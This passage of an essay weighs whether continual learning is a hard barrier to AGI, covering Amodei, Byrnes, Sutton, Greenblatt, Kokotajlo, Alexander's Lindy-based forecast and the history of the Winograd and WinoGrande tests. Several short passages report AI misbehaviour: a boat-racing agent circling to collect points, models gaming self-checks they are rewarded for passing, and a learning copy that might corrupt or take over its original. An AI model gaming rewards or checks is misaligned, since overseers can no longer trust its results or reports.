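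Amodei's figures also limit how much diffusion can explain. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and almost $10 billion in 2025. Even if slow adoption were the only constraint on revenue, a two-year delay at that rate would account for a factor of a hundred, and the gap Patel described is many times larger. Amodei did not claim that diffusion explained the whole gap. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," he said, adding that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed.

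Diffusion matters more to his forecast. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come a year or two after such a system arrived, or at a stretch five, though he found it hard to imagine the revenue coming later than 2030. He would not buy computing capacity as if the revenue would come on time, because being wrong by one year could bankrupt the company.

Byrnes's comparison to immigrants works best for an AI that can do a whole job. Companies already have payrolls, permissions and managers for people, so a capable immigrant can fill an existing role. A model that can do only four-fifths of a job can't fill that role, so someone has to rearrange the work around it. For such models, slow adoption is hard to separate from missing ability, because each missing ability adds to the work of adopting them.

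Some researchers avoid the problem by giving AI systems a business to run. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes vending-machine simulations and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. No legal department delays these systems, so their failures show more directly what they cannot do. The article reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and it lists the difference between tidy and messy work among the main unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. A more intelligent model can also be less useful. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged in December 2026 that the new GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he continued to use mostly an older model.

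## The view that continual learning is a different kind of problem

Amodei and Patel disagree about what continual learning will lead to, but both treat it as another in a series of missing abilities. Other researchers think it doesn't belong in that series. A system can show common sense, few-shot learning and multi-step reasoning in a single session. An examiner can put a question about everyday life, a few worked examples or a long calculation into the context window and mark the answer. If a network with fixed weights answers badly, a better network might answer well. But continual learning means that a system works better after six months than it did in its first week. If the weights haven't changed in that time, the network hasn't improved, however good it was at the start.

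### A fixed function and a changing one

A language model is a mathematical function, *f*. It takes a context *c* and a set of weights θ, and gives an output *y*. After release, θ stays constant:

y = f(c; θ)

A system that learns by changing its weights has a second rule. At each time *t* it acts, and then it updates itself from its latest experience, *e*:

yₜ = f(cₜ; θₜ)
θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, eₜ)

*U* is the update rule, which turns the old weights into slightly different ones. Developers apply such a rule throughout training and stop when they release the model.

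Scaling helps developers find a better θ. For any fixed set of exam questions, a model with the right θ may well answer them all, and larger models with more training may come closer to doing so. But by definition, no constant θ supplies *U*, so the dispute is over how much a system loses without *U*.

If a system can keep its experience only in its context window, it loses a great deal. Two different histories that leave the same text in the window lead to the same behaviour, apart from some randomness in choosing tokens, so whatever the system keeps must fit in the window. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most about 17 million bits, or two megabytes. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, about 100,000 times as much. The window clearly has far less room, although both figures are upper limits and neither measures useful knowledge.

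The conclusion changes if the system can store notes outside the model and fetch them later. The context window then only has to hold what the model currently needs, while the stored notes can keep growing. A computer's processor doesn't change when it runs a program that learns. In principle, a frozen model with unlimited external storage could also carry out any learning procedure by writing down each step. Showing that the whole system can't learn therefore requires evidence that notes fail in practice, not just that the weights are frozen.

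### Byrnes on imitation

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, tried to show why a frozen model would fall short. He was responding to the hope that a language model, which learns in pretraining by imitating what people wrote, might imitate people well enough to pick up their way of learning continually.

Byrnes starts with three systems that he thinks clearly learn continually: a 2013 network that learned to play Atari video games, a 2017 program called AlphaZero that mastered board games by playing against itself, and the human brain. All three can start with very little skill and become expert, with each new piece of understanding building on the last. They can also discover things that nobody showed them. Byrnes complains that people who discuss language models worry about losing track of information, when the harder problem is building new knowledge.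 He argues that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5, just as no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become an expert at 35.

He then imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each next move of the Atari network as that network learns the game Breakout. The Atari network starts with random weights and improves over a million rounds. The experimenters then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play alone. Byrnes doesn't believe it would keep improving over another ten million moves until it played far better than any play in its training data. To do that, it would have to reproduce, in temporary internal activity, what the Atari network did by changing its weights millions of times.

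With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could imitate a teacher that keeps learning, because it could consider every possible program and would eventually find the teacher's own learning algorithm. A real transformer can only find the closest match among the functions it is able to learn. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run them, with weights that actually change. Someone who does that has built a continual learner by writing a learning algorithm, without any help from imitation.

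Byrnes's argument is narrower than its title suggests. He accepts that a frozen language model can imitate a few steps of learning. He also thinks it can imitate an ordinary person, Joe, both as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying an abstract branch of mathematics. But he argues that it can't imitate the learning process that changed Joe, at least not well enough to work for a field missing from its training data. He says this doesn't show that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence.

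Researchers have tried something like the Breakout experiment. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on the learning histories of RL agents, a method they called algorithm distillation. Byrnes objects that such papers don't separate learning how to learn from learning the teacher's tricks. A person who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game may then win in two by copying the strategy that worked. A better experiment would end the training data while the teacher was still mediocre and check whether the student went on to surpass it. Byrnes knew of no paper that reported such a result. One reader offered a counterexample, but after going through its graphs with Byrnes, the reader conceded that the main graph didn't show this.

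Another reader trained a small network to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among gambling machines with unknown payouts. The training runs were 50 steps long, and the reader reported that the network kept learning until step 100. This was a toy problem, and the network was recurrent, an older type that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The result suggests that imitation can sometimes pass on a simple learning rule, so Byrnes's case depends on the claim that imitation won't pass on large, complicated ones.

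### Whether writing helps

Readers pointed out to Byrnes that a model can write as it thinks. To produce each token, a transformer passes the context through its layers once, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. This limits how many new ideas the model can build on top of one another. One reader said the number of learning steps is limited roughly in proportion to the number of layers, however long the context is.

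A second reader replied that writing removes the limit, because a conclusion from the last layer can become a token that the first layer reads on the next pass. If a model wrote itself a clear explanation of a new concept, its stored internal representation of that explanation could then function much like updated weights.

Byrnes answered by proposing a test. Developers would train a model on text without any linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in the context window and ask questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because nearly every sentence in the books connects one unfamiliar concept to another, and the model's own notes would be more text of the same kind, which it would read "with fresh eyes" on every pass. A human student would learn the material in weeks or months, because her brain changes as she reads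 and the early chapters start to make sense.

Nobody has run this test. Byrnes's opponent agreed that current models would fail it, but thought RL could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers and to look for better ones when it noticed it was confused. He also doubted that automating AI research requires learning this deep, since the field's main concepts are already in the training data.

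Byrnes has to claim that no possible text could explain the subject to such a model, which seems hard to establish by argument. A weaker claim, that learning through notes would be extremely inefficient, is easier to believe and would still give developers a good reason to look for another method.

In support of his prediction, Byrnes wrote in March 2026 that mathematicians had not seen language models come up with useful new concepts. Patel later said that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because a proof can be new without introducing new concepts, but it shows that a model can solve very hard problems with the concepts it acquired in training.

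### Sutton on experience

Rich Sutton objected in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that a language model learns what a person did in a given situation, while an animal learns what happens when it acts. He thinks this matters for continual learning because a learner needs some way to tell, during ordinary life, whether it did the right thing. An RL agent has its reward, and a system that predicts events can compare its prediction with what happened. Sutton said that a language model answering a user gets no signal about what the right answer would have been, and that it won't change if the user's response is unexpected.

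Patel pointed out that models working on a mathematics problem often abandon a failing approach and start again. Models trained with RL had also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to him to have a goal. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas an agent has to learn from experience what its actions do in the physical world. In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, Patel argued that imitation is a kind of RL with one-token episodes, and that what models gain from it can help them learn better from real outcomes. Even so, he expected that if language models reach AGI first, they will build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

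Sutton objects that models learn from the wrong thing and that they stop learning. The first objection is somewhat weaker now that developers train models more on outcomes, but the second is as strong as before because reinforcement learning also ends when a model is released.

Sutton cares about the second because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by getting to know a particular part of that world, including what the employer's particular clients like rather than what clients like on average. A language model has to fit all of this into its context, but in a continual learner, he said, "it just goes into the weights". The hypothesis directly conflicts with Amodei's hope that broad training will leave little to learn on the job.

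Sutton and Amodei also draw different lessons from "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton sees language models as using enormous computation but also building in a lot of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton saw no reason in principle why they couldn't, but said this approach had always turned out badly in practice because researchers became attached to the human knowledge. Like Amodei's argument, this one relies on past cases, and language models may be an exception.

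Investors are funding work based on Sutton's view. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), his former student David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for a company that has no product yet but will train systems without imitating human data. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, thinks fixed weights prevent a language model from producing truly new ideas by itself, and his company combines models with structured concepts that can change after release. The company's early demonstration is weak evidence for his view. Its system suggested a lattice like a butterfly's wing for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light, but Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's journalists gave it the same problem.

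### Learning a new game after release

Suppose a publisher brings out a board game as deep as chess, and quite unlike any existing game, a month after a model's release. A learner of Sutton's kind would play against itself many thousands of times. It would keep an estimate, V(s; θ), of its chance of winning from each position *s*. After play moves to a new position *s′*, it would adjust its weights so that the old estimate moved towards the new one:

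θ ← θ + α [V(s′; θ) − V(s; θ)] ∇V(s; θ)

The part in square brackets is how much the estimate has just changed. The last term, ∇V, gives the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for *s*, and α is a small number that keeps each step small. If the learner estimated a 50% chance of winning and then captured a piece that raised its chance to 60%, it would adjust the earlier estimate up slightly, perhaps to 51%. The same signal makes the learner more likely to repeat the moves that led to the capture. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the new estimate. This is temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent. Because the learner uses the same weights to evaluate every position, each correction also changes its estimates for positions it has never encountered.

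A frozen language model would start with the rules and its knowledge of other games, and might well play its first games better than the beginner that learns from scratch. It could avoid in its fifth game a trap it fell into in its second, as long as the record of the second game was still in its context window. But if each game and the reasoning about it took 20,000 tokens, a million-token window would be full after 50 games, and the model would have to start summarising earlier games.

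Its summary might include advice that would help any beginner, such as that early attacks usually fail, or that it is often worth giving up a piece to control the centre. But the difficulty lies in knowing when to give up a piece for a better position, which AlphaZero does with a patience that Sutton, who plays chess, admired. That knowledge consists of many small judgements, most of which a strong player could not write down. The frozen model would have to reason from general maxims in each new position, and its ability to judge a position at a glance would be the same in the thousandth game as in the first.

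A model with access to a computer could get around this. It could write a simulator for the game, train a small separate network with the update rule above, and use that network to choose moves. The whole system would become a strong player while the language model's weights stayed the same. Byrnes could fairly say that the training program did the learning, but that wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to win. This works because the game has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play it millions of times, whereas an employer's clients and colleagues are much harder to simulate.

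### Replies from in-context learning, notes and retraining

Amodei answers that a frozen network already learns in context. His main example in the February 2026 interview with Patel was coding. He said users of Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel suggested that coding is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei replied that this supported his point, because reading the codebase let the model do in context what might take a new engineer six months.

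Byrnes explains the success with code differently. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code could complete many eight-hour programming tasks by recombining familiar pieces, without learning anything new. Both explanations predict good results on ordinary software, but they differ on large private codebases built on unusual ideas. Amodei's account suggests that reading the code should be enough, while Byrnes expects models to fail more often.

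A related reply is that the learner is the whole system of model, notes and tools, which changes even though the weights don't. Byrnes answers by imagining Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who must design a cheaper laser range sensor using a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks. Grog looks up a rule about laser safety but doesn't know what a laser is. He would need years of study before he could use the database.

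One of Byrnes's critics objected that language models, unlike Grog, already have a base of understanding. Byrnes agreed that pretraining gives them a decent understanding of almost everything people have written down, and said this is why users don't often see them struggle as Grog would. This is a large concession about ordinary jobs, because much of what a new employee learns is particular facts in familiar terms, such as which client dislikes jargon, and notes can hold those well. Notes work less well for new concepts and for skill that comes from practice, as in the board game. Byrnes's argument doesn't show how much office work depends on either.

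The remaining reply is that developers do update the weights, by training new versions partly on data from use. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested treating all the successive models under one name as a single learner. A scientist who studied ChatGPT for two years without knowing how it worked would find that it had learned from the consequences of its actions, because users rejected some answers and later versions gave fewer of them. This learning is slow, but it works well for correcting mistakes that many users encounter. It does much less for a single employer whose corrections are a tiny part of the data, or who doesn't allow the developer to use them.

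Retraining also shows that a problem can be different in kind without being harder. Scaling cannot make fixed weights change, so in that respect the earlier barriers are a poor guide. But changing weights is routine in machine learning. Developers lack a way to do it well from the small amount of messy experience that one job provides, and success with common sense or reasoning is little evidence of how hard it will be to find one.

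### Why developers freeze the weights

One reason is the amount of storage that separate weights for each customer would need. All of a model's users can otherwise share a single set. If a model had a trillion weights of one byte each, copies for a million customers would take up a million terabytes. Developers can avoid most of this by leaving the main weights alone and training a small add-on, called an adapter, for each customer. Adapters a thousandth of the model's size would need only a thousand terabytes. One of Byrnes's readers was hopeful about this approach but thought current adapters were too small to hold a whole new field of knowledge. A customer would probably also have to train a new adapter whenever the developer replaced the main model.

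Keeping the weights frozen also has costs if the model has to rely on long contexts instead. Amodei told Patel that long contexts are difficult to serve because the developer has to keep the model's internal record of each user's context in the memory of its chips. Shared weights are cheaper for now, but another approach could become cheaper if customers wanted assistants with months of experience.

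Privacy is another reason. A developer can keep a note in one customer's database and delete it on request. A fact that training has spread through billions of weights is much harder to find and remove. A model that learned from several companies might also repeat one company's secrets to another. Giving each company its own copy of the model reduces this risk, but it brings back the cost of storing the copies.

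Safety is another reason, partly because testers can examine the same model that the public will use. Sutton also warned of a danger in systems that send out copies to learn different things and then combine what they learned. A copy might bring back something that corrupts or takes over the original, and he said that you "can lose your mind this way".

Amodei explained his suggestion of leaving continual learning out for safety's sake in a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. Millions of copies of an agent may face different situations, but they all have the same weights, so whatever values they got from training stay constant. He said this had made alignment, getting AI systems to act on the values their developers intend, easier than it might have been, and that agents that learned on the job would bring new alignment problems. He imagined an international agreement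 not to develop such agents. Though sceptical of international agreements in general, he thought this one might have a chance. However, a ban on changing weights would not cover an agent's notes, which can also change how it behaves.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, similarly worries about systems that learn entirely from their own experience. He told Transformer that models trained on human writing pick up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learns only from reward lacks this starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race.

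These reasons explain why a developer might keep a continual learner from the public, but not why it would go without one in its own laboratory, where it could run a single copy and train it on its own data. Anthropic was still working on the problem in February 2026, which suggests that it had no satisfactory method to hold back. Sutton attributes the technical difficulty to catastrophic forgetting and a shortage of automatic methods for making new learning carry over well to other situations. Developers therefore freeze the weights partly because they don't yet know how to keep changing them safely and usefully. If they learn how, the concerns about cost, privacy and safety will remain and may delay the public release of a system that learns this way.

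## The view that it is a real gap with a short research path

Other researchers accept that models don't learn on the job and that more compute alone may not change this, but they expect ordinary research to solve the problem within years.

### Greenblatt on checking work and learning from each example

In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of it but did not share Patel's doubts about RL. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by adjusting after a colleague tells them, or they see from the result, that something went well or badly. Developers could train a model on the same two signals, other people's comments and its own judgement of its work.

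Greenblatt thought this would currently work worse for models than for people, partly because models are bad at checking their own work, especially once training rewards them for passing the check. An AI video editor that wrongly rated faster cuts as always better would train itself to cut faster and faster. Models also have low sample efficiency, meaning they improve only a little with each example, which matters a great deal when an employer offers a few corrections a week. Greenblatt called these weaknesses "more like quantitative than qualitative issues" and said that models were improving at both.

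His proposal partly answers Sutton's objection that a language model gets no signal in ordinary use about whether it did the right thing. The model would supply the signal itself, so the method depends on how good its judgement is.

Greenblatt's later experience suggests that judgement is a serious weakness. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes his attempts to have models run large projects with little help. In software projects with reliable tests that were easy to run, the models could keep fixing whatever failed, and completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. In his safety research projects, the biggest obstacle was the models' poor judgement, including thinking that something was good when it wasn't. He believed that their judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to do tasks.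 The models were also not very good at using his advice, which is close to Patel's original complaint.

A difference of degree can still be enormous, and Greenblatt doesn't expect models to match the best human learners soon. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that the largest training runs will soon use 10²⁷, about 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as efficiently as a top human while using as much computation as a brain, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman. He concludes that models will either remain less efficient or need more computation for each example. In the meantime, he expects developers to work around the problem by building many practice tasks and by teaching a skill once and sharing it with every copy of a model.

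Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and a little RL would probably be enough for Patel's editing tasks. He guessed that nobody had made this into an easy product because other weaknesses limited models more in most kinds of work. Mowshowitz argued similarly in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, while companies had invested nothing comparable in training an AI for one job. This explanation was reasonable in 2025, but it becomes less convincing the longer developers work on the problem without solving it.

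Nathan Lambert went further in his reply to Patel, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He considers today's models to be AGI already and argues that the gap doesn't slow further progress. He expects continual learning to arrive eventually as a new type of AI, separate from the work of improving today's language models. He also predicts that scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Both predictions can hold if developers find a substitute for continual learning first. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such a substitute to the aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. Lambert is therefore as optimistic as Greenblatt about what models will be able to do, but he doesn't claim that true continual learning is close.

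### How large a discovery is missing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought AGI might well take a long time but doubted that continual learning would be the reason. He told Patel that the lack of it looked like a limitation that holds until someone discovers a "magic trick". His example of such a trick was RL on chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

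Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reached a similar conclusion more systematically in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety contributed substantially to the article, which builds on a definition of AGI that he and Adam Khoja developed with 31 other researchers. The definition compares an AI with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories, which the article treats as continual learning.

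The article sorts advances in AI into three sizes. Business-as-usual engineering improves known methods step by step. A standard breakthrough is about as large as the one that produced OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers did. According to the article, business-as-usual engineering should be enough for most of the remaining gaps, including weak vision and invented facts. It says continual learning needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift.

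Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities and zero for continual learning would score 90%, so his forecast requires more than half marks for continual learning. Khoja later said newer models had made him more confident.

The article gives little evidence for putting continual learning in the middle category. It notes that AI companies are paying more attention to the problem, and quotes Amodei saying that several ideas close to existing ones might work. It also describes this gap as the most uncertain. *Continual Learning*, a response to the same definition, argues that the missing ability makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict. That is too strong, since people can make rough forecasts of discoveries. However, two scores of zero give forecasters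 no trend to extend.

### Alexander's calculation

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to make such a forecast in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He granted, for the sake of argument, that language models can never become AGI and that the field needs a new paradigm. He then estimated how long one would take using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. By this rule, the wait for the next major discovery will probably last about as much longer as the time since the last one.

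Suppose that *T* years have passed since that discovery, and that the whole gap until the next one will last *L* years. If we have no idea where in the gap we are, the fraction already past, *T/L*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next discovery will come within *t* years if *L* is less than *T + t*, which means that *T/L* is greater than *T/(T + t)*. The chance of this is:

P(next discovery within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

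The chance reaches 50% when *t* equals *T*, and 25% when *t* is a third of *T*. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, nine years earlier, and modern deep learning (training networks with many layers) to 2010, sixteen years earlier. He therefore gave a 25% chance of another advance as large as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within about five. He concluded that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility of it arriving by the early 2030s.

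The result depends mostly on which past discovery is the right comparison. Alexander's own list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, and chain of thought. The same formula gives very different answers for these:

| Last discovery of similar size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
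| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

If Khoja and Hiscott are right that continual learning needs an advance like the first reasoning models, the top row applies and gives even odds by 2028. But we can't use the formula to check whether they are right.

The list also leaves out discoveries that other people would include, such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight, which became widely known in 1986. It has no entries between 1967 and 2010. Someone who used it in 1976 would have given even odds of another landmark by 1985, but the next one on the list came in 2010. The formula gives about a one in five chance of a wait that long, so the gap is consistent with it, but a 25% chance within three years can still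 mean a wait of decades.

The formula also assumes that we are at a random point in the gap and know nothing else that matters. But Alexander argues that the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and that AI will soon help them, so he regards his estimate of the wait as an upper bound. He could be right, but the formula counts any discovery that is as important as the transformer, including ones that do nothing for continual learning. Two of the landmarks on his list came after the transformer, and neither produced a model that keeps learning after release. If only half of such discoveries helped with continual learning, his 25% would fall to roughly one in eight.

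### Whether new methods arrive when scaling stalls

Alexander also argued that new paradigms have arrived when the old one stopped turning compute into better results efficiently. AI companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If that stopped, he expected a few months of confusion while companies tried out proposals they already had, after which progress would continue at the old rate. So he thinks the best forecast is still to extend the current trend, even if language models never become AGI.

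This fits poorly with his calculation. If companies find new methods when they need them, the nine years since the transformer mostly show that they didn't need another one, and are little evidence of how hard it would be to find. A few months is also optimistic. Patel pointed out that two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the idea behind o1 seems simple. Mowshowitz replied that those two years included having the idea and committing to it, and that building the system took about four months once people knew the idea worked. But companies would also have to find out which of the available proposals works.

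The lack of continual learning might not stall progress. Models could keep improving at mathematics and programming for years without learning on the job. Companies would then keep making money from scaling and, by Alexander's own reasoning, have little incentive to look for a new method. But Anthropic is already looking for one, so the incentive doesn't depend entirely on a stall.

People who hold this view can't rely on an important part of Amodei's argument. If continual learning needs a new method, the barriers that researchers overcame with more compute and data are weak evidence about when it will arrive. Cases where researchers had to find something new, such as RL for reasoning, are more relevant. Someone with this view can still expect AGI soon, but they need a separate reason to expect the research to go quickly, and research has no equivalent of the smooth curves that Amodei cites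 for compute.

### Kokotajlo on automated research

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, offered such a reason in his comment on Patel's essay. He gave even odds that models would learn on the job by the end of 2028, whereas Patel had said 2032. They mostly agreed about what would happen before then. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish. Kokotajlo thought this roughly matched his own forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2028. He expected such coders to speed up AI research so much that an advance that seemed likely in 2032 would come later in 2028.

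He also said the change might happen gradually, with developers fine-tuning a model every week, and eventually every day, on new data that included more and more of its own work. *AI 2027* imagines a clumsy version of this in early 2027 and a more elegant one by midyear.

Kokotajlo's dates have since moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that his median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

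In August the AI Futures Project published a simple calculation behind such forecasts. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over working unaided was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, the upper end of what METR found in one study, the date would be about a year later. METR thought its study had probably underestimated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

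By November the group had shortened its forecasts again, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues now think an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

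Greenblatt's dates are later. In April 2026 he gave about a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI would contribute more than all the human researchers at the leading AI company, with a median of early 2031. He wrote this before METR's report, which may have changed his mind. Neither his forecasts nor Kokotajlo's newer ones include a date for continual learning itself, but AI that can do all white-collar work must either learn on the job or be able to do the work without it.

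METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before supports Kokotajlo's argument, but doubling the pace isn't enough to meet his original date of the end of 2028. If continual learning would otherwise have taken six years, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2032, working twice as fast would bring it to the end of 2029. Meeting the original date would require research to go three times as fast on average. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

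Evidence also suggests that AI helps much less with messy research than with tidy tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had projected. Greenblatt likewise expected excellent performance on easily checked software to speed up research only moderately before expensive experiments, a shortage of good ideas or another limit held it back. Research on continual learning may be especially hard to speed up, because testing whether a system improves over six months of work takes six months unless researchers find a shorter test that predicts the result.

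## Common sense: the claims, the tests and what changed

Common sense includes the everyday knowledge that a large object won't fit in a small box. Several critics thought, for different reasons, that language models could not acquire it. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he thought no program could pass by statistics alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tried out GPT-2 in January 2020 and concluded that its knowledge was "superficial and unreliable" despite its enormous training (quoted in Alexander, *My Bet*, 2022). Marcus wanted researchers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accepted statistical methods but thought machines would have to learn about the world by watching it.

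### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque named his test after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

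"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The program receives one of the sentences at random and has to identify which object is too large or too small.

The pairing defeats many shortcuts. A program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, no better than guessing. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so a program could answer correctly without understanding the scene. Levesque expected that, without such clues, a program would need to know something about objects and containers.

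Early results seemed to support him. Six programs entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on facts that their builders had supplied for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Three years later, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, reported 90.1% on the standard set of 273 Winograd problems. They also listed earlier scores on that set:

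| System | How it worked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (2016) | Word representations with added commonsense knowledge | 52.8% |
| Web search (2018) | Looked for evidence in search results | 57.1% |
| Older language models (2018) | Pretraining on large text collections | 63.8% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Transformer with pretraining on web pages | 70.7% |
| BERT (2019) | Transformer with pretraining, then about 1,900 practice problems | 72.2% |
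| RoBERTa (2019) | BERT with more pretraining, then the same practice problems | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | The same model, with over 40,000 practice problems instead | 90.1% |
| People | | 92.1% to 96.5% |

### What raised the scores

Comparing the last three systems gives a rough idea of where the gains came from. RoBERTa was an improved BERT trained for longer on more text, so most of its 11-point lead over BERT probably came from scaling. Fine-tuning on a much larger set of practice problems added another seven points.

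But both models already had the transformer design and pretraining. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* argues that most of the advance came with the smallest of the new models, and that making them bigger mostly made their existing strengths more reliable. It is a useful warning against crediting scale with every change that came as models grew.

The dependence on practice problems was a serious weakness. Sakaguchi and colleagues built a harder test, WinoGrande, on which people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, after training on 160 practice problems, and 79.1% after training on about 41,000. The researchers estimated that RoBERTa would need more than 118,000 to match people, who need no special practice.

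Later models did well on WinoGrande with much less help. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of the test, reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5% with only a few examples in its context window. It also reports that scores for Meta's Llama 2 models rose from 69.2% with 7 billion weights to 80.2% with 70 billion. The Llama 2 results are better evidence that scale improves scores than the comparison of BERT with RoBERTa, because RoBERTa's developers also refined the training method, while Meta trained the Llama 2 models in broadly the same way.

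### Whether the test measured common sense

Some researchers had warned that a program might pass the test without any common sense. Douglas Hofstadter told Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would solve one narrow problem without advancing language understanding. Two months later, Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

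The test also contained shortcuts that its creators had missed. Other researchers found that word associations gave away the answer to 37 of the 273 problems. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which people say of roofs much more often than of trees. These problems alone can't explain the high scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%.

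However, neural networks can find patterns that people don't notice. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore paid online workers to write tens of thousands of new problems, trained simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal representations of them, and discarded the problems that the classifiers could usually solve. In one discarded pair, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because it found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other, and the task was to decide which toys "them" meant. A program could solve both versions by matching "exciting" with the toys the monkey loved and "dull" with the ones it ignored.

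After fine-tuning on the smaller set of about 1,900 problems, RoBERTa scored 83.1% on Winograd's test but only 58.9% on WinoGrande, the filtered one. This suggests that hidden patterns had helped it a lot, though the filter exaggerates the difference because it removed the problems that RoBERTa's own representations made easy. GPT-4's later score shows that a model could do well without those patterns. But WinoGrande had been public for years by then, so some of its problems may have been in GPT-4's training data.

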